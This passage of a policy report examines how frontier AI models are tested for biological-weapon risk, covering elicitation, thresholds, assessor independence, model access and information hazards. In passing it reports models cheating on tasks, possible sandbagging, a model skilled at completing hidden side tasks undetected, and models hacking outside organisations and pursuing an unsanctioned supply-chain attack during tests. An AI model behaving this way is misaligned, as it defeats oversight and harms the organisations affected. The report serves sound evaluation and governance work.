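The researchers then tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using instructions written by a model. A person loaded the robot and passed any error messages back to the model, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. The novices in the 2025 trial had to do this kind of work themselves, so that trial's reassuring result may not hold for an attacker with access to an automated laboratory. However, three runs of a routine procedure don't prove that robots can replace skilled people.

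### Other things that distort the scores

The robot experiment also shows how much a score depends on elicitation. The model did better in the laboratory than in the computer simulation, where it could check its work but didn't always do so. In the laboratory, someone made it fix its errors before the robot started. An assessor who had run only the simulation would have underestimated the model. Novices underuse models too, since in *LLM Novice Uplift* the models often scored higher alone than with a novice in charge.

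Models are also hard to compare with people because there is no agreed way to equate a scientist's time with a model's tokens. In one of Anthropic's tests, people were told to spend at most two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of computing and a million tokens. An assessor can make a model look better or worse by changing the model's limits.

Refusals usually lower a score without showing that the model lacks the ability. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models refused the *ABC-Bench* task on suppliers' safety checks every time. SecureBio reports that refusals make some newer models score lower on its index than older models in the same family. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 tasks and solves 18 of the other 20. Its score is 18% if refusals count as failures and 90% if the assessor leaves them out. Neither figure is right if the model refused the hardest tasks.

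A test of refusals can't replace a test of ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that, in one benchmark, a model's refusals were a poor guide to the risk of the proteins it designed.

Models may also behave differently because they are taking a test. The clearest figures come from outside biology. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable. Cheating could distort scores on biological tests in the same way.

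A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on tests would look safer than it is. Anthropic says it found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1's use inside the company. But it also says the model is one of the most capable it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a model that was worse at avoiding detection.

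Some high scores owe more to flaws in the test than to the model's ability. Questions may resemble text the model saw in training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that models can solve some tests on genetic sequences from simple clues such as a sequence's length. Anthropic tries to avoid overlap with training data by using unpublished sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company.

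Other tests have become too easy. Anthropic treats a score on the virology test as notable if it matches the experts' average of 22%, and its recent models score far above that. Anthropic also plans to drop a test on DNA suppliers' safety checks, because the marking can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not.

### How developers reach their verdicts

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

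Anthropic has never announced that a test proved a model had crossed the first threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. It has treated its leading models in 2026 the same way, and says it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1.

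OpenAI has similarly used its "High" rating for biology as a precaution. It first applied the rating in July 2025, to ChatGPT Agent, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026, it said it was "treating" the new versions of GPT-5.6 as High in biology and chemistry.

The precaution is sensible, since waiting for proof would mean waiting for a trial with several hundred people. But it means the two companies' verdicts on novices are based on what their tests could not rule out. A developer can restrict its own product on this basis without convincing anyone, while an authority that ordered the same restriction might have to defend it in court.

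Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, but the automated tests did not decide that verdict. On one test of biological design, the model matched the best of the 57 people who had taken it. Most of them were probably strong candidates, since Dyno drew them from the top of the American job market. The model also passed the threshold for notable capability on a second test. Anthropic regards both tests as early indicators that can't establish CB-2 capability on their own.

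The verdict rested mainly on expert opinion. Experts in biology, chemistry and weapons defence worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave it a 4, and the median among the biologists was 2. They found that it rarely produced original ideas, reassured users about real obstacles and made errors only a specialist would catch.

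One exercise gives some evidence against Anthropic's conclusion. Five teams, each with a biologist and someone skilled at using language models, planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that the model can make up for some missing expertise, which is what CB-2 is about. But the plans existed only on paper, and the specialists were not among the few world-leading experts the threshold refers to. Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, though another assessor could have given this exercise more weight.

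The verdict can also depend on how the threshold is worded. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas, the earlier description of CB-2 focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording, which Anthropic calls a clarification, looks harder to meet, because a model can help such a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An assessor using the old wording might have concluded that the model did cross the threshold.

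### Whether two assessors would agree

Suppose the Belgian laboratory and a rival both assess the mid-2025 models, and both accept every figure in the laboratory trial. The Belgian laboratory passes the models because the trial doesn't show that they help novices. The rival fails them because the interval reaches 2.62, so the trial doesn't rule out that they double a novice's chances. Neither has made a scientific mistake. They disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, and further analysis of the same data won't settle that.

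Experts also disagree about how much a model helps. When three chemists rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. They may have asked it for different things or had different ideas of what counts as help. With only three raters, replacing one could change the average considerably.

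Ackerman and colleagues handled disagreement by discarding any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from the median. They report that this moved the medians by less than 2%, so it probably did little harm in their pilot. Discarding outliers would be a bad rule for a certifier, because a dissenting expert may be the only one who noticed that an answer would work.

Assessors can also disagree about how much a body of evidence proves. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. A biological assessment requires the same kind of judgement, although this dispute was not about biological tests.

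A regulator could measure how much qualified teams disagree by giving three of them the same version of a model, the same harm scenario and the same four weeks, and having them reach their verdicts separately. Accredited laboratories already compare their measurements in this way. If the teams disagreed, the regulator could check whether they had obtained different scores or had interpreted similar scores differently. Different scores would call for better testing methods, while different interpretations would call for a clearer threshold.

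### What a certifiable threshold would have to specify

Two assessors could apply a threshold in the same way only if it specified in advance most of the choices that developers now make case by case. The table gives an invented example of such a threshold for novices.

| Choice | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Who receives the help | Adults with no more than two weeks' laboratory experience |
| What they have to do | A fixed set of harmless tasks that about 20% of them can complete unaided |
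| Comparison | The same people's resources without any AI model |
| Acceptable uplift | Less than twice as many successes |
| Burden of proof | The developer must show this with 95% confidence |
| Version of the model | The most capable version available, without safeguards |
| Elicitation | A minimum amount of engineering time, computing and training for participants |
| Refusals and cheating | Scores reported both with and without the affected attempts |
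| Expiry | A new assessment if a short biology test rises by more than 5 percentage points |

The mid-2025 models would have failed under this rule because the trial could not rule out a doubling, but they would have passed if the assessor had to prove the danger. Scientists can advise on most rows of the table, and a standards committee could work out the testing details, but legislators or a public authority should choose the acceptable uplift and the burden of proof.

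Even this rule would require a trial of about 260 people in total, assuming a 20% success rate, and the eight weeks of laboratory work would take up most of the three months between releases. A more practical rule would use cheap written tests for most models and reserve the trial for occasional checks on whether those tests still predict what people can do. Nobody can make that prediction with much confidence yet, because one trial of one generation of models is not enough to calibrate a written test.

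A threshold for expert help would be harder to write. There are too few world-leading specialists for a randomised trial, and no written test can establish that a model could replace them. A certifier would have to rely on a panel of experts, with rules on its size, what the experts may ask, how they score the model and how many high scores mean it has crossed the threshold. Those rules would make the verdict easier to repeat, but the experts could still all be wrong.

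To assess the risk from novices, testing a model's safeguards may now be more useful than testing its abilities. If Anthropic and OpenAI already treat their leading models as potentially dangerous when used by novices, a certificate based on ability alone would either be refused to all of these models or give the regulator no new information. Safeguards are easier to compare, for example with the BioTIER benchmark, which SecureBio used on GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator could set a minimum refusal rate and a minimum rate of useful answers to harmless questions, and check both within days.

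But BioTIER mainly measures how a model responds to direct requests, and a determined attacker will keep trying after a refusal. The British institute got round the safeguards of every system it examined. A rule on safeguards would therefore also need to specify how long skilled testers must try to break them and how much dangerous help they may obtain before the model fails the test.

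## Whether enough assessors can be both expert and independent

People who test models for biological risk need practice on frontier models, and most have got it from the developers, who control which testers get access before release. SecureBio, for example, knows how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves without its trained refusals because OpenAI provided that version of the model. A regulator that insists on experience will therefore mostly find organisations that have worked for developers, and ruling out those with ties to developers would leave it mostly with beginners.

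Some of the ties between assessors and developers are social. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Evaluators and developers often know each other and think alike about AI risks, which could create a "monoculture". In biology, they might all picture the same kind of attacker and overlook another.

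### One laboratory under three sets of rules

Suppose the Belgian laboratory finished testing a model for Developer A eight months ago and advises Developer B on safeguards under a current contract. It now has the chance to assess a new model from A, B, or Developer C, which it has never worked with. The table shows what it could do in each role. For the first role, the table assumes that legislators had extended Article 31 to models.

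| Whose model | As a notified body | As an independent expert under Article 92 | As an external evaluator under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a former client | Article 31 bars it while it advises B, A's competitor | The Commission weighs both contracts | Free to act |
| B, a current client | Article 31 bars it | The Commission weighs both contracts and would struggle to justify the appointment | B has to judge whether its own adviser is independent |
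| C, no past dealings | Article 31 bars it while it advises B, C's competitor | The Commission weighs both contracts | Free to act |

Under Article 31, the laboratory's advice to B is the problem. Its earlier test for A would not count against it, because notified bodies may assess the same client repeatedly for a fee. The article sets no waiting period, so the laboratory could end its contract with B and apply for designation a few days later, although the notifying authority might doubt that it had become independent so quickly.

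Four months from now, the 12-month rule for Article 92 would no longer require the Commission to consider the test for A. The Code sets no fixed period and leaves the judgement to the developer.

A sensible rule would combine the first two. An adviser who later tests the same safeguards is assessing its own work, so a ban is justified. The conflict doesn't end with the contract, so a waiting period is needed too.

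### Stricter rules and their effect on supply

Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, compares the Commission's March 2026 draft of the Article 92 rules with the rules of two EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for a drug company in the previous three years, and its restrictions also cover unpaid advisory roles. The European Food Safety Authority makes experts declare their interests from the previous five years, including research funding. Both agencies publish the declarations. Uuk, who wrote for the Future of Life Institute, objects that the draft covers contracts but omits research funding, seats on advisory boards and access to computing power.

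An evaluator without enough computing power may be unable to work at all. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that teams which designed their own tests were at most partly independent if others controlled the computing power, funding and access to models. If the Belgian laboratory ran its agent tasks on free computing credits from a developer, it would have no income to declare, but the developer could stop the work by cancelling the credits.

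Uuk proposes stricter rules in two stages. Until 2 August 2028, only current ties would count, so the laboratory would have to stop advising B but could then evaluate any of the three models. After that date, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would exclude it. If a paid test counted as a conflict, the laboratory would have to wait four more months because of A and a year after it stopped advising B. Ties between one and three years old would count only if the laboratory was evaluating a model from the same developer.

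The second stage could exclude almost everyone with experience. Suppose there are ten qualified organisations and eight developers, and each organisation tests models for three of the developers every year. A ban based on recent ties to *any* developer would exclude all ten. A ban based on ties to the developer *under assessment* would leave, on average,

10 × 5/8 ≈ 6 organisations.

The narrower ban is much more practical while the field is small. The broader one would leave the Commission with only organisations funded entirely by public money or donations, and few of those have tested a frontier model before its release.

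### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that payment affects what assessors report comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where certain factories had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly divide 473 factories into two groups (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories in one group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other group, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

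Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

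Some auditors worked in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the new system. This result matters most for AI because it means that an assessor's honesty may depend on the arrangement they work under, so checking their qualifications and character isn't enough.

The rest of the Gujarat experiment is harder to apply to frontier models. It changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the repeated measurements. Engineers could go back and measure a chimney again, but nobody can remeasure a model's true biological risk. A repeat test might reveal that an assessor had miscounted a score, but not that it had interpreted ambiguous results too leniently. Gujarat also had many auditors with similar skills. If only three organisations can assess a frontier model and two of them have ties to its developer, excluding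 those two leaves only one, so the assignment can't be random.

There is no evidence that biological evaluators falsify results the way Gujarat's auditors did. Commercial pressure is more likely to affect which tests they agree to leave out and how they word their conclusions.

### A levy on developers

Kalkar and colleagues propose something close to Gujarat's central fund. They compare the present system to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their securities to another agency if the first refused a top rating. Under their plan, the law would make developers pay into a fund in advance. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay an evaluator for each job.

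Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. A developer could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills, but it couldn't choose a replacement. The evaluator would receive its fee in agreed stages, whatever it found, because paying it more for finding more failures would give it a reason to exaggerate. A charity whose donors fear engineered pandemics may have a similar reason, so independence from developers doesn't guarantee neutrality.

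Kalkar and colleagues belong to organisations that evaluate AI and would probably gain work from a levy. Their plan is still better than the voluntary alternatives. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first instalment. This fund could start sooner because it needs no legislation. But the Forum is the developers' industry body, and its members could stop contributing after an unwelcome report. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta for more money.

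A regulator could also appoint assessors case by case, without a fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a bank or insurer and appoint the reviewer itself, and the firm has to pay. This approach would suit a model that had already raised suspicion, but not routine assessments before release.

Developers could easily afford a levy. Suppose eight developers each submit three models a year and an assessment costs $500,000. The fund would need

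8 × 3 × $500,000 = $12 million a year,

or $1.5 million per developer. That is 0.3% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which Illinois requires an audit. Laboratory trials would cost more, but developers could share the cost of an occasional one.

### Assignment, waiting periods and published contracts

The other remedies would work best alongside a levy. Purely random assignment makes little sense when evaluators have different skills, because it might assign chemists to run a virology test. Kalkar and colleagues would first select the evaluators competent to do the job, then rotate among them or let them compete. Even two or three candidates would be enough to stop a developer from relying on a favourite, provided someone else chose between them.

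Waiting periods can also apply after an assessment, so that an assessor doesn't soften a report in the hope of a job. Uuk wants to bar Article 92 experts from working for any provider for 12 months afterwards. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that nuclear regulation, banking supervision and auditing have similar rules. But the rules limit people's careers and could make recruitment harder, and a new evaluator has to learn a developer's systems from scratch. Charnock and colleagues consider a blanket ban on people with past connections to developers impractical and undesirable, and would rather have conflicts disclosed and managed.

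Developers and evaluators could start publishing their contracts at once, and this would be the cheapest form of disclosure. Readers would learn who chose the tests, how long the evaluator had, how much it was paid and whether the developer could cut anything from the evaluator's report. Developers could keep technical details in a confidential annex. Evaluators would still want repeat business, but any that had accepted poor terms would have to defend them in public.

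### How many specialists there are, and what they cost

Nobody appears to have counted the people who combine biology, security and AI evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum calls expertise in both AI and a field such as biosecurity "a rare combination". The number needed is also fairly small. If each of the 24 assessments in the levy example took six people six weeks, the work would come to

24 × 6 × 6 = 864 person-weeks,

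or about 20 full-time posts at 44 working weeks a year. Two separate teams for every model would need 40. The true number would be higher because developers often release models at around the same time, but universities already train far more microbiologists than this.

Keeping the specialists is harder. In 2025, the British AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, while Anthropic often offered researchers more than $300,000, plus shares. A new postdoctoral biologist on the US National Institutes of Health's standard pay scale earned about $62,000. An evaluator can therefore outbid a university for a virologist more easily than it can outbid a developer for an engineer. But developers will also want to hire the virologist once she has learned to test models.

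Non-profit evaluators also have to raise money before they can hire. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that AVERI, a think tank that promotes AI audits, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff. Its donors included employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer. An auditor ought to disclose such ties, even though the donations don't come from the developers themselves. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, ran a call for research proposals on capability evaluations that closed in April 2025 and offered typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million. Such a grant can pay for a new test, but it won't keep a team available whenever a developer releases a model.

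Large consultancies could expand faster. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. But consultancies mainly give advice, and Article 31 would prevent them from combining that with certification.

Training could widen the pool of assessors. Kalkar and colleagues propose a professional certificate that evaluators would have to renew. Candidates would take practical tests, some disguised as ordinary work, a method forensic laboratories use to check their analysts. No institution yet exists to run this scheme. Uuk wants the Commission to fund training and keep a public register of evaluators who have worked with the AI Office. The British institute, AISI (2026), reports that the international network of public AI institutes has completed its first guidance on best practice for outside evaluators. The quickest way to train more specialists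 is to recruit working biologists, because an experienced virologist could probably learn to evaluate models within months, whereas an engineer would need years to learn virology at the bench.

### Insuring the assessor

A specialist that wanted to become a notified body would also need liability insurance. Insurers base their prices on past claims, and they have no record of claims over biological attacks aided by a certified AI model. Suppose the Belgian laboratory wants €50 million of cover. The insurer's expected annual loss is €50,000 if the chance of a full claim is 1 in 1,000 a year, but €500 if the chance is 1 in 100,000. An insurer that can't tell which figure is right will charge for the higher risk or refuse cover. A standard clause used in the London insurance market since 2003 already excludes losses from chemical and biological weapons.

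Governments have dealt with similar risks by limiting liability or taking on part of it. The United States caps the liability of nuclear operators, and since 1993 the British government has backed Pool Re, which reinsures damage from terrorism. Article 31 allows a member state to assume a notified body's liability. Without such help, a laboratory of 30 people might get no insurance, however good its biologists were, though large certification groups could probably get some.

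### The evaluators' own rules

Evaluators have begun to set standards for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose launch event featured speakers from METR, SecureBio, Transluce, AVERI and RAND, has a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access to the model, computing power, time, and control over its methods and conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues write that, under AEF-1, people should also stand aside if they or a close relative own shares in the company being evaluated.

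SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, asks some companies to cover the cost of its tests and takes no money from others. It refuses any payment that depends on the results. It also tells readers if its access was too limited, or if material it removed from a report affects the conclusions.

SecureBio's principles set no waiting period between paid tests, so the Belgian laboratory could follow them and still test A's model again straight away, provided that it disclosed the earlier contract. SecureBio itself decides whether it has kept to the principles. The people who write the standards also tend to come from the same few organisations. McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote the reporting standard STREAM, include staff of both SecureBio and METR. This overlap is hard to avoid in a young field, and the rules are good. The AI Office could give them more force by making compliance with AEF-1 a condition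 of appointment and removing evaluators that break it.

### Doing more with fewer specialists

The shortage would matter less if assessors shared the work. Kalkar and colleagues would allow several organisations to form a consortium, as long as one of them remained accountable for the result. Biologists and engineers could then contribute their expertise without learning each other's profession. Thurnherr and colleagues note that much of the work of developing biological tests, such as tests of how well a model troubleshoots experiments, needs no security clearance. This makes it easier to recruit from universities.

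Sharing tests would also save time. Suppose each of the 24 assessments requires 20 days of a virologist's time to write and check questions, or 480 days in total. If a public body commissioned one shared set that took 150 days, and each team spent three days adapting it, the total would be

150 + 24 × 3 = 222 days,

less than half as much.

But a larger team brings more ties. In the earlier example, a single organisation had a 5 in 8 chance, or 63%, of having no recent ties to a given developer. For a consortium of three such organisations, with unrelated ties, the chance that none of them has worked for the developer is

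(5/8)³ ≈ 24%.

If every team uses the same set of questions, they also all repeat the same mistakes, and a single leak could spoil the test for all of them.

Automation can do much of the work of running and marking tests, but someone still has to check the results. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack, they had so much material that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as "often-unreliable". Automated marking can also bring back the conflict of interest, because the developer under assessment may have made the model that does the marking.

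Sharing and automation save the most time in writing and running tests. Ties to developers do less harm in this work because other people can check the questions and repeat the runs. A regulator could therefore accept questions from experts who have worked for developers, and apply the strictest independence rules only to the people who interpret the results. If each of the 24 assessments took two of these people six weeks, seven full-time posts would cover the work, and a levy could pay salaries close to what developers offer.

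## Access to the models and to dangerous information

To assess a model properly, even an expert and independent team needs enough time with the right versions of it, and access to biological knowledge that could be dangerous if misused. Both kinds of access are risky because a careless assessor could leak the model or the knowledge.

### Three levels of access to a model

The Code of Practice requires developers to give external evaluators appropriate access but doesn't define what access is appropriate. In a paper on dangerous-capability tests, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including everything in the level below. The last column of the table matches common security measures to the access each level gives.

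| Level | What it opens | Errors it helps prevent | Security the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black box" | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, and versions without refusals or filters, for at least 20 business days | Mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability | Accounts with strong log-ins and expiry dates; safe storage for transcripts |
| AL2, "grey box" | Also the probabilities behind the model's answers, the filters' responses, and further training on the evaluator's own data | Underestimating a model because of weak elicitation or too few runs | Also screened staff, and strict control over any version they retrain |
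| AL3, "white box" | Also the model's internal calculations, the filters themselves, details of the training data and full internal test reports, for more than 20 business days | Missing hidden abilities or deliberate underperformance | Also work on the developer's premises or through a tightly controlled interface |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum the Code allows, and suitable for minor updates or models with low systemic risk. This is their interpretation, not the AI Office's. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 was too limited by their standard, because SecureBio had six weekdays and no version of the model without trained refusals.

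AL2 makes some measurements more precise. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question. If the Belgian laboratory asks the question ten times, its estimate has a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points. With AL2 access, it can read the 30% directly from the model's probabilities. This works only if the model answers at once. If it reasons first, the probabilities depend on the reasoning, which varies from run to run, so the laboratory has to repeat the question anyway.

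Further training is probably more valuable for biology, because it gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could get from the model. This matters most for open models and those that customers can retrain.

The case for AL3 is less certain. Researchers have used this kind of access to find hidden behaviour in open models, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed one. The Belgian microbiologists would also need to work with someone who could interpret a model's internal calculations. An evaluator with only a week would hardly have time to use the extra information.

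### Protecting the model from its evaluators

In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert cite this case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), their study of how thieves, spies or careless staff could misuse an evaluator's access. They consulted 39 experts and wrote the study for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google.

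They consider the ability to change a model's internals, including through further training, the riskiest kind of access, because someone could remove the model's safety controls or insert a hidden trigger. Charnock and colleagues, by contrast, think that AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that developers could offer it now.

The developer can reduce the risk by letting the evaluator retrain a separate copy on the developer's own servers, so that no customer uses the altered version. But the copy is still dangerous, since the evaluator may have trained it to be as helpful as possible with hazardous biology. Someone has to control who uses it and delete it afterwards.

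Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators use hardware security keys, screen their staff and pass a security assessment before they get access. They assign most of the technical protection to developers, which helps small evaluators. A laboratory of 30 people can use security keys and train its staff, but it could hardly build a data centre secure enough to hold a frontier model's weights.

Hurel and colleagues also suggest that developers and evaluators log and review the evaluators' sessions, which would help them notice someone using a stolen password. But the logs could reveal the evaluator's secret test questions to the developer, which the Code is meant to prevent. One solution is to record who connected, when, and how many questions they sent, but not the text of the questions.

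A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the owner can't read. It could eventually let an evaluator run its questions on a model without the evaluator or the developer seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues say such tools must become more efficient and easier to use before developers can rely on them at scale.

### Keeping the model inside the test

In 2026, misconfigured tests, including some run by outside organisations, let models reach real companies' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations. In October, AISI, a British public assessor, published an analysis of an incident of its own, in which Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software or a service that the real target relies on).

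Agent tasks in biology could go wrong in a similar way. In the *ABC-Bench* task on DNA suppliers' safety checks, an agent with a live internet connection and a means of payment might place a real order. The assessor therefore needs an isolated network, imitations of outside services, and staff who watch the agent and can stop it.

The ability to contain a model safely should be one of an assessor's qualifications. Article 31 requires notified bodies to have adequate cybersecurity, but this usually means keeping intruders out rather than containing a model. The Code's list of qualifications for evaluators doesn't include containment either. A regulator could ask for a report by security specialists who have tried to break out of the assessor's test environment.

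### Why good test questions are dangerous

Testing whether a model could help an attacker past a difficult step requires writing down which step is difficult and what a good solution looks like. The question shows a reader where attackers get stuck, and the answer key may show how to continue. This is an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. A quiz on textbook microbiology avoids most of this hazard but reveals little about biological-capability risk.

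Results can also be hazardous. A detailed table of scores could help an attacker choose a model. Full transcripts are worse because they may include information about specific pathogens, effective ways to set up the model, or weaknesses in its safeguards, as Charnock and colleagues warn.

Test writers can avoid some of the danger by using harmless tasks that require the same skills, as the researchers did in the laboratory trial with novices. But they then have to show that someone who can do the harmless task could also do the dangerous one, and the evidence for that may itself be hazardous.

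Evaluators also keep questions secret so that models can't learn them during training. This reason no longer applies once they retire a question, but retiring a hazardous question doesn't make it safe to publish. An evaluator could therefore publish its retired questions on general virology to show the quality of its work, but might never be able to publish the most revealing ones.

### Checking a secret test

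A developer whose model fails a secret biology test can't ask another laboratory to repeat it, as the manufacturer could if a notified body found that the toy car catches fire too easily. Other scientists also can't check the answer key for mistakes, such as the 40 wrong answers in the earlier 200-question quiz example.

Evaluators who use private test sets can let a few outside specialists review the questions. They can also publish a digital fingerprint of the set before the test, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a question. But every additional reader adds to the risk of a leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the questions in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

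1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6% with 6 readers, and 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45% with 60.

A small review panel is therefore reasonable, but opening the questions to the whole field is not.

Redacted reports are another compromise, and the reporting standard STREAM allows them if an independent third party has seen the redacted material. Developers sometimes offer less. In 2025, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. The assurance disclosed no dangerous information, but METR had to take it on trust.

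Developers can also share the full details with the authorities alone. The Code requires signatories to send the AI Office their complete model report, redacted only where national security laws require it, while the public may see just a summary. This is the best arrangement for the most dangerous material, provided the AI Office has biologists who can understand it.

Appeals are harder to arrange, because a developer that faces a penalty has a right to see the evidence. The European Commission wrote its rules for this, in Regulation 2026/1755, mainly with business secrets in mind. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. On request, the developer also gets copies of the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer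 has named in advance may see the full file. They can't pass anything on, and the Commission can make them read documents on its premises.

This procedure could work for a hazardous test. The developer's outside virologist could check the answer key in a room in Brussels, and the Commission could then let her tell the developer how many answers were wrong without describing them. But the developer would have to find an outside virologist who understood model testing, and the Commission would draw its own assessors from the same small pool.

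In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold documents even from these outsiders. It must weigh the harm that disclosure would do to whoever submitted the document against the developer's right to defend itself. The rule doesn't mention harm to the public, which is the main concern with a dangerous biology question. The Commission might be able to treat questions written by its own staff as internal documents, which it can normally keep secret, but the case for this would be weaker for questions from a contractor. The Commission could solve the problem by adding public safety as a ground for withholding a document.

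### Security clearance in the EU

Some useful knowledge is secret by law, such as what intelligence services have learned about attempts to make biological weapons. EU classified information has four levels, from Restricted to Top Secret. The EU institutions have their own rules for storing and sharing it, but the member states vet the people who handle it. Anyone who handles information above Restricted needs a security clearance, which a national security authority grants or refuses after checking the person's background. Access also requires that the person needs the information for their work.

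The Belgian laboratory needs a sponsor to get a clearance, usually a public body that wants to give it classified work. The Belgian authorities would then vet the staff involved. They would also check the laboratory's premises, ownership and procedures if it were to keep Confidential or Secret documents. The Commission would also need France's consent before showing the laboratory a classified French report.

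Regulation 2026/1755 doesn't list security clearance among its conditions for independent experts. They must promise confidentiality, and the Commission must assess whether they have proper information-security protocols, or access to them, before appointing them. That may be enough to protect a developer's trade secrets, but the Commission would need cleared experts to work with classified intelligence. It should sponsor a few biologists for clearance in advance, because vetting can take months.

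Clearance won't solve the wider problem of information hazards, however, because much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is unclassified and is found in published papers or in specialists' heads. An assessor could produce a hazardous document just by combining public facts.

### American tests against classified knowledge

US government laboratories have used classified knowledge, mainly about nuclear weapons, to test models. In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude in a classified setting to see whether it would reveal dangerous information. The agency also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could use without learning the secrets behind them. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a filter based on this work, which distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with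 96% accuracy in early tests.

President Biden extended the idea to biology in October 2024, when he told the Department of Energy and other agencies to plan classified tests of whether models add to chemical and biological threats. European governments could copy the nuclear arrangement, in which officials do the secret work and give the developer something it can use. But classified knowledge would probably add less in biology, because virologists publish most of their findings, whereas American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone creates them. Intelligence could improve the harm scenarios, but a working virologist would be better at judging a model's laboratory advice.

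A European regulator also couldn't check a classified American verdict, or which models are covered by the executive order that President Trump issued on 2 June 2026. The order asks developers to submit certain models to the US government voluntarily for 30 days before release, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that a classified threshold determines which ones. By contrast, published law sets out the AI Office's powers. RUSI also reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

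### The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

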